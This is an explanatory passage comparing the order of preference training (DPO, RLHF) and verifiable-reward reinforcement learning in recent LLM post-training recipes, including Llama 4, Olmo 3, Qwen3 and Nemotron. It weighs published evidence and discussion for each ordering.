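Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 put DPO before RLVR. Meta used the reverse order for Llama 4, with light SFT, then online reinforcement learning, then light DPO. According to Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), SFT and DPO could over-constrain the model before reinforcement learning and lower its accuracy in reasoning, coding and maths. Meta removed more than half of its SFT data as too easy, and used DPO at the end for "corner cases" in response quality.

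The arithmetic of GRPO makes the argument plausible. If a model solves a hard problem in 20% of its attempts, a group of eight samples has an 83% chance of including at least one success. If earlier training has narrowed its responses so that it succeeds in only 2%, the chance falls to 15%, and the model learns nothing from most groups. But Meta published no scores for the alternatives and didn't separate the effect of SFT from that of DPO. The argument also doesn't hold for every model, since DPO raised the share of AIME problems that Olmo 3 solved within several attempts.

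Lambert and colleagues made a more direct comparison by starting RLVR on GSM8K from a model after SFT and from one after DPO. Both reached the same rewards on the training problems, but the SFT-only model moved further from its starting point to get there. Stronger starting models usually did better on the test set. These results favor keeping DPO before RLVR, at least when DPO has improved the model. However, the comparison covered only one small model on grade-school maths and didn't test DPO after RLVR.

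Most newer recipes put preference training late. According to the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Xiaomi's MiMo 7B and the larger Qwen3 models followed R1's order, which ends with a stage that mixes verifier and preference rewards. General RL lowered Qwen3's code score by about a point and a half. Llama-Nemotron Super also had RLHF late in training, but it gained in maths and code.

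Timbers says in the Interconnects discussion that DPO has largely disappeared from the leading recipes since R1, and that preferences now enter through the reward in reinforcement learning. Lambert attributes this to DPO's role in correcting small flaws left by SFT on other models' text, which matters less for developers who generate their own data. Timbers suspects that fashion has driven some of these changes more than rigorous comparisons. He points to Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, which kept a traditional RLHF stage after its verifier training and gained a lot from that stage.

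*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* comes closest to testing the order itself. Training only on checkable tasks did little for performance on uncheckable ones and sometimes lowered it, and the reverse was also true. Training on one kind and then the other brought significant improvements, whichever came first. For a model that has to do both, the evidence for including both kinds of training is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular order. No published comparison tests DeepSeek's limit of 400 steps or Meta's late DPO by changing only when preferences are introduced, with the same model, data and amount of training.
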